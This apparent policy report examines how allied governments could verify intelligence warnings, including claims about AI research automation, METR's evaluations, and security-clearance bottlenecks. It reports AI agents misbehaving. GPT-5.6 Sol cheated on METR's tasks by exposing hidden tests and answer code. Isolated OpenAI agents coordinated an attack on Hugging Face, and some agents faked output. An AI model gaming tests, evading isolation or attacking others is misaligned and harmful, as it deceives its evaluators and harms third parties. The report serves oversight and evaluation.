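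The Intercept reports that Pentagon analysts argued Russia was spending far more on the deployment than a bluff would require. The French had also reasoned from cost, but they considered a different cost and reached the opposite conclusion about the same troops.

German officials reasoned much as the French did. They took the build-up for an attempt to pressure Ukraine, and one recalled colleagues saying that Putin "has to be crazy to do it", according to Sweijs and colleagues' *A Friendship Betrayed* (2025). Believing the warning would also have been expensive, because Germany imported more than half of its natural gas from Russia, and its gas industry lobbied hard for the relationship. Repeated warnings did lead Berlin to make some preparations, mostly economic.

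It is less clear what German intelligence told ministers. Michaels's *Caught off guard?* reports that critics call the BND's warnings weak, while BND officials say nobody listened. The BND's chief, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave hastily by car. A commentary on Nordot cites this as fairly good proof that Washington had not shared the details of its intelligence widely. The trip is weaker evidence than that, because Kahl might have made it even if he had read all the details and still expected a bluff.

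The Ukrainian government's doubts reinforced those of French officials, who pointed out that Kyiv itself did not expect a large invasion. But according to Hvylya's *Don't Listen, It's Nonsense*, a senior Ukrainian official recalled that the French and Germans had told Zelensky to ignore the American and British warnings as "nonsense". If that is right, the French and Ukrainian governments each doubted the warnings partly because the other did.

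American policy made the warning less convincing too. Biden announced in December that he would not send troops to Ukraine, and a French diplomat thought it an "inappropriate mix" to predict an invasion while ruling out a military response. Allies judge a warning partly by what the sender does about it. They would find a classified American paper on runaway AI research less convincing if the president were calling such fears a hoax.

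The Five Eyes countries were more receptive. Sweijs and colleagues credit the pooling of intelligence, which gave those countries a fuller picture, and note that Canada and Britain moved faster than some European allies. Pooling may explain the difference, but France and Germany were also mediating between Russia and Ukraine and hoped the talks would succeed. The study cannot separate the effect of better access to intelligence from the effect of hopes for the talks.

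After the invasion, France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, said publicly that the Americans had been right, while his own services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. The head of French military intelligence, Eric Vidaud, left his post within weeks, reportedly because of the failure, according to The Washington Times (2022).

The French were largely right about how much Russia would lose by invading, but they wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. American analysts judged Russia's intentions correctly but at first underestimated Ukraine's ability to defend itself, which a senior American official later called "a failure of the imagination".

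### Doubting the facts and doubting the inference

In the winter of 2021, Washington and Paris worked from the same facts and reached different conclusions. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary during the Iraq war, had argued that allies who share the same facts tend to agree. Byman quotes him approvingly, and he may well be right over many years of cooperation.

An ally can doubt the facts in a warning, as the Americans should have done with Curveball, or accept the facts and doubt the inference, as the French did with the Russian troops. These doubts need different answers. If analysts had questioned Curveball in 2002, they might have exposed him, because the wall and his fluent English were already on record. More satellite images would have done little to persuade the French, who had their own.

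Doubting an inference is sometimes wise. In the same estimate that relied on Curveball, most American agencies concluded that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The tubes were real, but they had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and investigators later found that rockets were the best explanation. An ally could have examined one of the tubes and still reached the wrong conclusion.

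In practice, the two kinds of doubt overlap. Russia did have a plan of attack, and the French might have been less sceptical if they had seen how Washington learned of it. But a plan does not prove that a leader has decided to carry it out, because armies also plan for wars that never happen.

A warning about AI research automation would raise both doubts. The United States might tell France that an American laboratory was improving its models twice as fast as before, that AI had caused most of the change, and that the process would soon sustain itself. The first claim is mostly a matter of fact, and French scientists could test it if they had the models and the scores. The second is harder to test because it depends on how fast the laboratory would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe, and the third is a forecast. METR was unsure what had caused the speed-up at Anthropic even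 after 11 weeks inside the company, so access alone would not settle the second claim.

The two governments would need to agree on how to interpret the evidence for the forecast, preferably before it arrived. Their economists could start with Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which sets the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity for each step up in AI capability, compared with about 9% today. A new measurement of 14% would alarm both governments if they both accepted this condition, but if only Washington did, Paris could see nothing unusual in it.

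French and American officials could have made a similar agreement about Ukraine in the autumn of 2021 by asking each other what they would expect to see in January if Putin were bluffing, and what they would expect if he were not. The French might then have found it harder to drop one argument about the army and keep making the other. Nothing in the interviews suggests that officials made such an agreement.

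Sharing judgements can also spread mistakes. In 2001 several intelligence services met to discuss the Iraqi source known as Curveball, and all judged his core reporting reliable, though none had checked it well enough. Agreement among allies is much more reliable when at least one of them has seen the underlying evidence for itself.

### Does publishing intelligence persuade allies?

The Ukraine disclosures have a good reputation. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Western agencies did their job, since they provided warning and policymakers amplified it. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) sets a more demanding test, whether the recipients of a warning see value in it and use it. Some officials might conclude from Ukraine that publishing secrets persuades allies better than briefing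 them in private.

There is little evidence that publishing the intelligence persuaded allies. Merkel and Macron were sceptical after Biden's private briefing in October 2021, and their governments remained so after the Washington Post article in December. The French changed their view of the Russian army in January, but Sweijs and colleagues attribute that to new assessments from the American and British governments and do not mention the press. Washington was briefing allies and publishing intelligence at the same time, so nobody can say with confidence what effect either would have had alone.

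The Iraq case also gives little support for publishing intelligence. Powell's speech was one of the most prominent public uses of intelligence in modern history, but France and Germany opposed the war and issued a joint declaration with Russia against it in 2003. They disagreed with Washington about what to do, and could do so without doubting that Iraq had weapons, which other major intelligence services also believed. An ally that appears to reject a warning about AI might likewise believe it but oppose the chip controls that come with it.

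In 2021, Washington wanted to persuade governments, win public support for sanctions, and spoil any Russian pretext before Moscow could use it. It also hoped to prevent the invasion, but Putin attacked anyway, as Arab News' *US intel predicted Russia’s invasion plans. Did it matter?* notes. Zelensky feared that the publicity would cause panic.

Publication had the clear advantage of letting everyone compare the prediction with events. In December officials predicted an attack from several directions by about 175,000 troops, and in February nearly 200,000 attacked from several sides. American credibility had been rising as the build-up matched the forecast, and the invasion then confirmed the prediction. Byman reports that intelligence sharing with allies expanded afterwards.

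A government could use the same approach for AI research. If an unreleased American model completes seven of ten long research tasks, Washington could tell its allies, publicly or in confidence, what score it expects the best models on the market to reach within six months. The allies could check the forecast by testing those models when they came out. They would learn nothing about the company's methods, and a run of accurate forecasts would give them a reason to believe the next one.

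The drawback of waiting for events to confirm a forecast is the delay. Washington's published forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine came true after 83 days, too late for the allies that had waited for proof.

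## Checking a claim about AI research: the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

An ally that cannot wait to see whether a forecast comes true must check the evidence behind it, but even a careful test by an experienced evaluator can be hard to check. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, all from the same test runs: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

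### How METR fits a time horizon

A time horizon describes how long tasks take a skilled person. It does not show how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to an entire day, and records which ones it completes. It then fits a curve to the passes and failures by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an outcome changes with some quantity. Here the quantity is the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is

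chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half.

A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so h depends largely on its results on the few longest ones. Suppose b is 1, and take some invented pass rates. A model that passes 32% of the tasks that take a person 24 hours has a time horizon of about 11 hours. If it passes 75% of them, the horizon is 72 hours, and if it passes 92%, the horizon is 276 hours. The last two horizons are far longer than any task in the set, so estimating them requires extending the curve past the data. The method therefore works less well for the best models, because a few changed results can make the estimate several times longer or shorter.

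### Three answers from one set of runs

The results that changed were the ones where GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same way.

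| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining data effectively gave no useful upper limit.

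Each rule is open to reasonable objections. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was quicker. This rule could also overstate the model's ability, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. It would also overstate Sol's ability if Sol cheated mostly on tasks it found hard.

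METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have scored differently with different prompts.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. An ally checking the judgement would therefore need evidence that is missing from the table.

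### If an ally received only one figure

If American officials had sent London only the 11.3-hour figure, without the method, British officials would probably have concluded that OpenAI had done nothing new. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, that figure is roughly level with the one for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and below the one for Claude Mythos.

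The 270-hour estimate is nearly seven working weeks. Officials who received it might have thought that an AI could now take over a research project, and called an urgent meeting. The 71-hour estimate might have looked like a sensible middle value, although it has the widest interval.

An American official could pick whichever of these numbers best supported a preferred policy without saying anything false, and the ally could not detect it. Two honest agencies could also send different figures, and the ally might wrongly suspect one of lying.

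The sender could avoid most of this by adding one sentence explaining that the estimate ranges from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how the testers count attempts in which the model broke the rules. That sentence would reveal nothing about the model's design or the content of the tasks.

### Four levels of checking

An ally can check a claim about AI at four levels, and each reveals more than the one before and costs the sender more.

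| Level | What the ally can learn | What the sender risks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the conclusion | What the sender believes, and how confidently | Little beyond the conclusion itself |
| Reading the methods and raw transcripts | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Developers could train on leaked tasks, and transcripts may expose company secrets |
| Re-running tests on the model | Whether the result survives a change of tasks, prompts or scoring rules | Outsiders learn about an unreleased model, and may use it without its safeguards |
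| Placing staff inside the laboratory | How the company uses AI in its own work | Trade secrets, staff time and control over what outsiders discover |

An ally that saw only METR's conclusion about Sol would not know that the model had cheated. An ally with the transcripts, which record everything the model did in each attempt, could decide for itself which attempts broke the rules and recalculate the time horizon. An ally with access to the model could rewrite the instructions and see whether Sol cheated less.

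OpenAI gave METR the third kind of access. METR could use the finished model and a version without some of the usual restrictions, and read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, so METR never held a copy that someone could steal. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reported that this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

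### Does AI lead a quarter of the research?

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research in August concerns what thousands of people and agents did at work, which a test of a model cannot measure.

An ally that reads only the conclusion must trust the company's choice of words. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared Anthropic's public August report with the private version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models that existed in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Brinsa adds that METR thought it more informative to describe the speed-up as roughly twofold than as less than twofold.

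Reading the methods can expose a weak argument. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the staff survey behind the company's conclusion had too few respondents and that its questions were not detailed enough. METR also criticised the survey's framing and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. But it could not work out the right answer from a badly designed survey. An ally that read the method behind the 26% would learn that Claude models had rated the work, but not how a careful person would have rated it.

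Anthropic could add examples from its work records, but the ally would not know how the company had chosen them. Fifty examples of Claude plainly leading the work would be consistent with a true figure of 5% or 50%.

Re-running tests would not settle the question either, because a capable model might lead most of a company's research or none of it, depending on whether staff trust it and managers let it use enough computing power. An ally might also test the wrong model. Anthropic finished training the latest of the unreleased models behind its speed-up in September or October, and METR knew them only by codenames, according to The Indian Express.

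Only people inside the company can see how it uses AI, and even they may find it hard to interpret. According to METR's description in thezvi's post, its staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and learned that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by making contributions entirely on its own. An allied official who read that Claude "leads" a quarter of the work might easily have assumed that AI was contributing mainly on its own.

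METR's view of what might slow progress also changed several times as the company gave it more detailed information. An allied delegation on a two-day visit might have left with one of the earlier views.

METR was there to measure the pace of progress, so the 26% still needs a separate check. An evaluator inside Anthropic could choose 300 tasks at random from a complete list of one month's tasks, read the records of each, and ask the people involved what the AI had done. If the true share were 26% and every task counted equally, the sample would usually give a figure between 21% and 31%. Two people could probably do this in a few weeks. They would need the complete list, because the sample would not be random if the company chose the tasks.

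The evaluator and the company might still disagree about what "leads" means. They could find out by separately rating the same 50 tasks before starting on the rest.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outsiders examine the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of that examination in unusual detail.

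Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The questions did not cover the company's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

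According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that in a thorough independent investigation, the investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and eventually received transcripts covering the vast majority of the relevant activity. They did not investigate the training, and they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and closed to its own researchers.

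The three visits show what an ally would gain by having people on the premises. During the first two, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. The team pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were in the first set. To test the larger set, METR chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. The new material led the team to expand and revise its account substantially. If OpenAI had sent only the first set to a foreign government, its officials might never have learned that the set was incomplete.

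Agents had faked some of the output in about 7% of the transcripts that METR studied, although all the cases it found were small experiments. An ally that received even complete transcripts without being told this might have taken them as a faithful record.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun doing so. Six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

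Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on similar risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the company builds its models. METR may publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains.

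These terms are better for an outside reader than those of METR's November assessment, a separate project in which Anthropic could redact anything non-public. It is unclear whether these narrower rules would have let METR publish its evidence on what was driving the speed-up.

METR obtained this access gradually. It reviewed a pilot risk report for Anthropic in October 2025, and in March 2026 it looked for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its internal agents, according to METR's *Featured Research*. An allied government would probably have to build trust in a similar way. AISI has already built some through its work on Anthropic's safeguards.

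OpenAI's pledge was less advanced. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described it as a promise to introduce a similar approach. OpenAI had already hosted METR for the Hugging Face investigation, but only for a short visit with an agreed list of questions, whereas a resident team could choose its own questions.

None of the evaluators that Anthropic named in October represents a foreign government. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. METR and SecureBio are American. Accenture is legally based in Ireland, but it is a commercial firm whose work for Anthropic does not inform the Irish government. Britain therefore learns nothing from the scheme beyond what the evaluators publish.

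The team also has only six people. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the officials whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is probably right about a full audit, since six people cannot read everything a company of this size writes about its risks, but checking one figure, such as the 26%, is a much smaller job.

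### The sender's objections

A company or government that holds the evidence has good reasons to refuse the deeper kinds of checking, starting with the risk of theft. Evaluators can re-run tests while the model stays on the company's computers, so the tests need not expose it to copying. But they often need a version that will not refuse dangerous requests, and a hacker who stole their login could misuse it. Evaluators inside a laboratory see much more, and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit them.

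Companies worry at least as much about commercial harm. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings, but it still withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive to show METR. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, according to ETV Bharat, and companies usually control their disclosures closely before a public offering. A government that wants to send the evidence must persuade the company to accept these risks for the benefit of a foreign state that may offer the company nothing in return.

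Checking also takes time. METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, and the company finished training at least one new model during that time. The Hugging Face investigation took only four weeks from agreement to publication, but it dealt with a single incident. Evaluators already working on site could answer a new question much sooner.

### Partial remedies

Allies could agree in advance on a joint set of tests and on how many attempts a model gets, how long each may last, and what counts as cheating. For Sol, they could have agreed to treat cheating as failure, publish the other two figures beside the first, and repeat the runs with clearer instructions. Agreed rules would also help prevent confusion like that over the 57% and 5% scores of 2024. Each government could keep some of its tasks secret from the other, so that a leak from one government would not expose the whole set.

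They could also share the work. Having three people attempt each of ten 270-hour tasks, to establish how long each task takes, would require 8,100 hours, or about four years of one person's work. Without tasks of that length, evaluators will keep getting estimates like Sol's, which depend on extrapolating a curve beyond the data.

Allied experts could read a few hundred pages of work records and transcripts in a secure room. The Hugging Face transcripts were far too long for that. Many ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than a human researcher's. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, although other copies of Sol had been among the agents on the message board. An ally might reasonably object to studying a company's conduct with that company's own model.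 The room would therefore need plenty of computing power, and preferably a model from another developer.

The company would also want to check what the visitors wrote. In METR's case, OpenAI allowed the public account to include only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

The third possibility is an evaluator that both governments trust. According to The Decoder, Amodei has called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas, including automated AI research, with a government agency able to block unsafe models. If Britain and the United States accepted the same evaluator, it could report the same finding to both, and the company would have to give only one team access.

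The evaluator would still depend on the company's goodwill. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR said its staff knew that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would reduce this pressure, and a second evaluator with different funders would also help.

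An ally that doubts METR's findings about Anthropic could start with the full report METR gave the company, which is about 100 pages long. The public version omits most of the strongest evidence. With Anthropic's consent, a few British scientists could spend perhaps two days reading the full report in a secure room and questioning the METR staff who wrote it. They would see evidence from inside the laboratory without spending 11 weeks there, and could judge whether "about twice as fast" was a fair summary.

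## Who is cleared to judge the evidence

British scientists could read METR's full report on Anthropic with only the company's permission, because the secrets in it belong to the company. An American intercept from a foreign laboratory would be harder to show them. Everyone in London who read it would need a security clearance, and at least one reader would need to know how laboratories train models. Few people have both, and clearing another expert usually takes months.

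### Why the two skills have to meet

Suppose the NSA tells GCHQ in a classified report that a foreign laboratory's newest model scored 60% on a set of AI research tasks, up from 35% two months earlier. An analyst there with no machine learning experience might not think to ask whether the laboratory had given the new model more attempts or time, or trained it on the tasks. Any of these can raise the score without making the model better at research.

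A university researcher would immediately ask about all of this, but can't see the report. The analyst could ask the researcher a general question, such as what might make a score jump, but would probably get a dozen possibilities and have to work out alone which one applied. The deciding detail might be a line in a log, and the analyst might not see why it mattered.

Technical skill is not enough either. The germ factory Curveball described was technically plausible, and an engineer could find a forged research log just as plausible. Judging the evidence therefore takes a small team of intelligence officers and AI researchers who can all see the same documents and argue about them. British and American weapon designers could do this in 1958 because both governments had already cleared them.

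### How many testers the institutes have

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026 and a budget of £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. Its staff work on at least seven subjects, including hacking, safeguards, people's emotional or political susceptibility to AI, and autonomy, which covers how well AI systems can do AI research. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

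CAISI is much smaller than AISI, which had more than three times its staff in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That suggests CAISI employs dozens of people. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put it at about eight times. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counted a government loan on top of CAISI's $10 million a year.

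If the British government ever wanted to warn the American government about a laboratory in Europe, it would need to convince CAISI's staff. They are few but have a good reputation. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was the centre's head of AI safety in July. But the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had lost other staff. The administration had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

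Australia was still setting up its institute in May 2026, so it probably has far fewer testers than Britain.

### Who can get a clearance

The two British clearances that matter most here are Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). SC allows regular access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret material. DV allows regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. The British government's guidance, *National security vetting*, also requires DV for any access to Top Secret codeword material, which agencies restrict further to protect particular sources. An intercept from inside a foreign laboratory could well be codeword material, in which case someone with only SC could not see it.

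The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and sponsors their visas. Its *Careers* page says that Security Check clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting (DV) at least ten. A Canadian researcher who moved to London in 2024 can test unreleased models for AISI today, but would normally have to wait until 2034 for DV.

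Nationality can matter as well as residence. The AI Security Institute (AISI) set aside its open hiring policy in one advert, for a *Research Scientist* to work on chemical and biological risks. It accepted only people who could meet the DV criteria, which it described as "largely restricted to UK nationals". The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, asked applicants for a 2026 post requiring DV to state their nationality at birth and any second nationality.

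American agencies generally clear only US citizens, though they can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to a particular programme. Foreign researchers are important to American laboratories, and the June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models covered some of the company's own employees.

### How long a clearance takes

Governments measure vetting times differently, so the figures below give only a rough comparison.

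| Clearance | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Top Secret, defence contractors | 243 days | Average of all cases, reported September 2026 |
| US Top Secret, across the government | 205 days | Average of the fastest 90%, October to December 2025 |
| UK Developed Vetting | 95 days | Target for 85% of cases, reported January 2023 |
| Australian Positive Vetting | 184 days | Median for the year to 26 November 2026 |
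| Australian Positive Vetting, priority cases | 84 days | Median for the same year |

The 243-day figure comes from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, and includes 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate the applicant and 126 to decide. The 205-day figure comes from the *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026), published by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees American vetting reform. It leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The council's next report, the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), says investigations for the highest-risk jobs had fallen from 157 days to 60, again for the fastest 90% of cases. Those 60 days cover only the investigation, and the decision can take another four months.

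Britain publishes less about how long vetting takes. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* found in January 2023 that the vetting service had missed its DV target since May 2021. In November 2025 the minister responsible, Dan Jarvis, told MPs that the service was now meeting all its targets (*United Kingdom Security Vetting*, Jarvis, 2025), but he declined to give average times in answer to another question (*Vetting*, Jarvis, 2025). The service reviews its targets regularly, so the 95-day target may be out of date.

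Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, seems to count in working days, so 184 days would be more than eight months. Its priority cases take less than half as long, so a government can get a particular person cleared faster if it considers that person important enough.

AI research can change a great deal in the time it usually takes to get a security clearance. An engineer who applied for an American Top Secret clearance at the start of February 2026 would on average have received it in early October. By then, Claude's share of Anthropic's research had risen from almost nothing to about a quarter.

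### Who is left in the first week of a crisis

The estimate below is for a case in which Washington sends London a warning on a Monday and asks for a view by Friday. It starts with the staff on AISI's autonomy work and adds people from other teams who could run tests of AI development. Every number is an assumption except AISI's published total of more than 100 technical staff.

| Step | Top Secret codeword | Secret | Unclassified |
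|---|---|---|---|
| Can run AI development tests | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Eligible for the clearance (half for DV, five in six for SC) | 12 | 20 | Not needed |
| Already hold it (one in three for DV, three in four for SC) | 4 | 15 | Not needed |
| Free that week (three in four) | 3 | 11 | 18 |

On these assumptions, three people could look at an intercept and 18 could look at an unclassified test. The real figures may be quite different. AISI works closely with the security agencies, so it may have cleared more of this group than assumed in the table. But ministers and agencies also tend to want cleared people for other work, so fewer than three in four might be free in a crisis.

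Three people can still do useful work, as the three-person team that investigated the Hugging Face attack did in four weeks. With only five days, three British scientists could read an American assessment, question the people who wrote it and find its weakest points. They would have little time to run their own tests, and they couldn't ask the other 21 testers for help with anything that would reveal what they had read.

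A partner with only six testers, in the same proportions, would have an average of 0.75 people free to see the codeword material, so in many weeks it would have nobody. Its government would then have to trust the American assessment or rely on the British one, which it could do only if the United States allowed Britain to share it.

The level of classification matters more than any other assumption. Clearing every eligible tester in advance would raise the first column from three to nine. Writing the same evidence so that it needs only a Secret marking would raise it to 11, without anyone being vetted again.

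### Arrangements that already join the two skills

In the United States, the two kinds of expert can meet through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies who work on AI and national security. CAISI's agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the taskforce (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). An intelligence agency can therefore supply secret test questions, and CAISI can supply people who know how to run a model properly. Five laboratories have agreements of this kind, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, though it is unclear how many were classified.

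TRAINS could be a good group to judge evidence of research automation before it goes to an ally, but its published purpose is national security testing, and it is not known to cover AI research. Its members are all American officials, so an ally would still need its own people to check the conclusions it received.

Britain has several looser links. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, was AISI's interim director until Henry de Zoete took over in 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as AISI's directors in November. A director who knows both organisations can arrange a meeting quickly, but that link is lost when the director leaves. AISI also has national security figures on its advisory board and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

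*Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), from AISI's parent department DSIT, states that the institute works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, universities and industry that studies how AI affects national security. The laboratory could in principle let academics work on secret problems, which would suit this task well. But both the laboratory and the cyber centre deal mainly with security, and reading a research log for signs of automation takes different skills from finding a vulnerability in a network.

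The closest match may be a team inside the AI Security Institute (AISI). In October 2025, AISI advertised for a *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* to study where AI is heading, track warning signals and brief senior officials. Applicants needed Security Check (SC) clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting (DV). This work is very close to judging an ally's warning about research automation, and AISI evidently expected some of the team to see secret material.

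### Clearing people before the warning

A government could avoid the delay by clearing more testers now. AISI could require some new researchers on its autonomy team to be eligible for DV, as it did for chemical and biological risks. Six researchers on the top package in the 2025 advert, £145,000, would cost about £1 million a year including pension contributions. That is 1.5% of AISI's annual funding and about 12% of CAISI's.

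The harder problem is that such a rule would exclude good people. If half the best candidates have lived in Britain for less than ten years, AISI would have to choose from the other half. It could limit the loss by applying the rule to only a few posts, but people in the other posts could not help with the most sensitive evidence.

British researchers also can't get a clearance on their own. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the guidance for applicants, explains that an employer or other sponsor has to confirm that the job requires a clearance, and that the clearance belongs to the sponsor. A department that wanted a reserve of cleared academics would first have to give each of them a defined role, and start again whenever one of them left that role.

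Some researchers will refuse DV clearance. The interview usually takes about three hours and covers family, money, political views, past drug use and foreign travel. Cleared staff often have to report trips abroad, and may need permission before they publish anything close to their secret work. AISI currently attracts people by offering chances to publish, outside collaborations and occasional remote work from abroad. Researchers build careers on publications, so losing some of those freedoms could matter more to them than the interview. AISI could limit these losses by keeping cleared staff on open research most of the time and showing them secret material only when there is evidence to judge.

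### Short-term access for named experts

A government could instead keep a list of experts and clear them quickly when it needed them. British rules already allow some access without the usual clearance. A person with only the basic employment checks can see Secret material in exceptional cases, under supervision and with written permission from a security team, and an SC holder can occasionally see Top Secret material in the same way. The codeword rule has no such exception, so an expert brought in at short notice could probably read a Secret summary but not the intercept it came from.

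The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of new staff at American agencies start work before vetting is complete, on a preliminary determination based on a few quick checks. The council wants these determinations to take no more than 45 days for most high-risk jobs by late 2028. That would be much faster than 243 days, but still too slow to help in a crisis that lasts a week.

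Faster vetting also weakens security. Ordinary vetting failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, and a quick check would catch fewer spies like him. An expert from an AI company also poses a commercial problem, since he or she can't unlearn a rival's method after reading about it. An academic with no company ties would be safer, but may never have seen the inside of a leading laboratory. If the evidence is American, Washington would also need to accept the expert, and it might more readily accept someone it had approved a year earlier than someone whose name it had just received.

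### Borrowing people who are already cleared

Secondments can work faster because they use clearances that people already hold. The US Department of War takes up to two days to accept someone vetted by another part of the department. A GCHQ analyst could spend a year running tests at AISI, or an AISI researcher with DV could spend a year at GCHQ, and either would bring back some of the host's skills. The 2024 memorandum between the two AI institutes mentions staff exchanges, so an AISI scientist could perhaps join a TRAINS test if the Americans agreed. But AISI would then be lending out one of the very few people who could help in a crisis at home.

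Pay makes it difficult for ordinary government bodies to hire cleared technical staff. AISI's £145,000 package combined a base salary of £68,770 with a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230, so an office that paid only the base salary would offer less than half as much. In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised a 12-month software post that required SC eligibility and paid between £45,505 and £51,241. The minimum for AISI's researcher post was £65,000. The two jobs differ, but a good engineer with a clearance could easily notice the gap.

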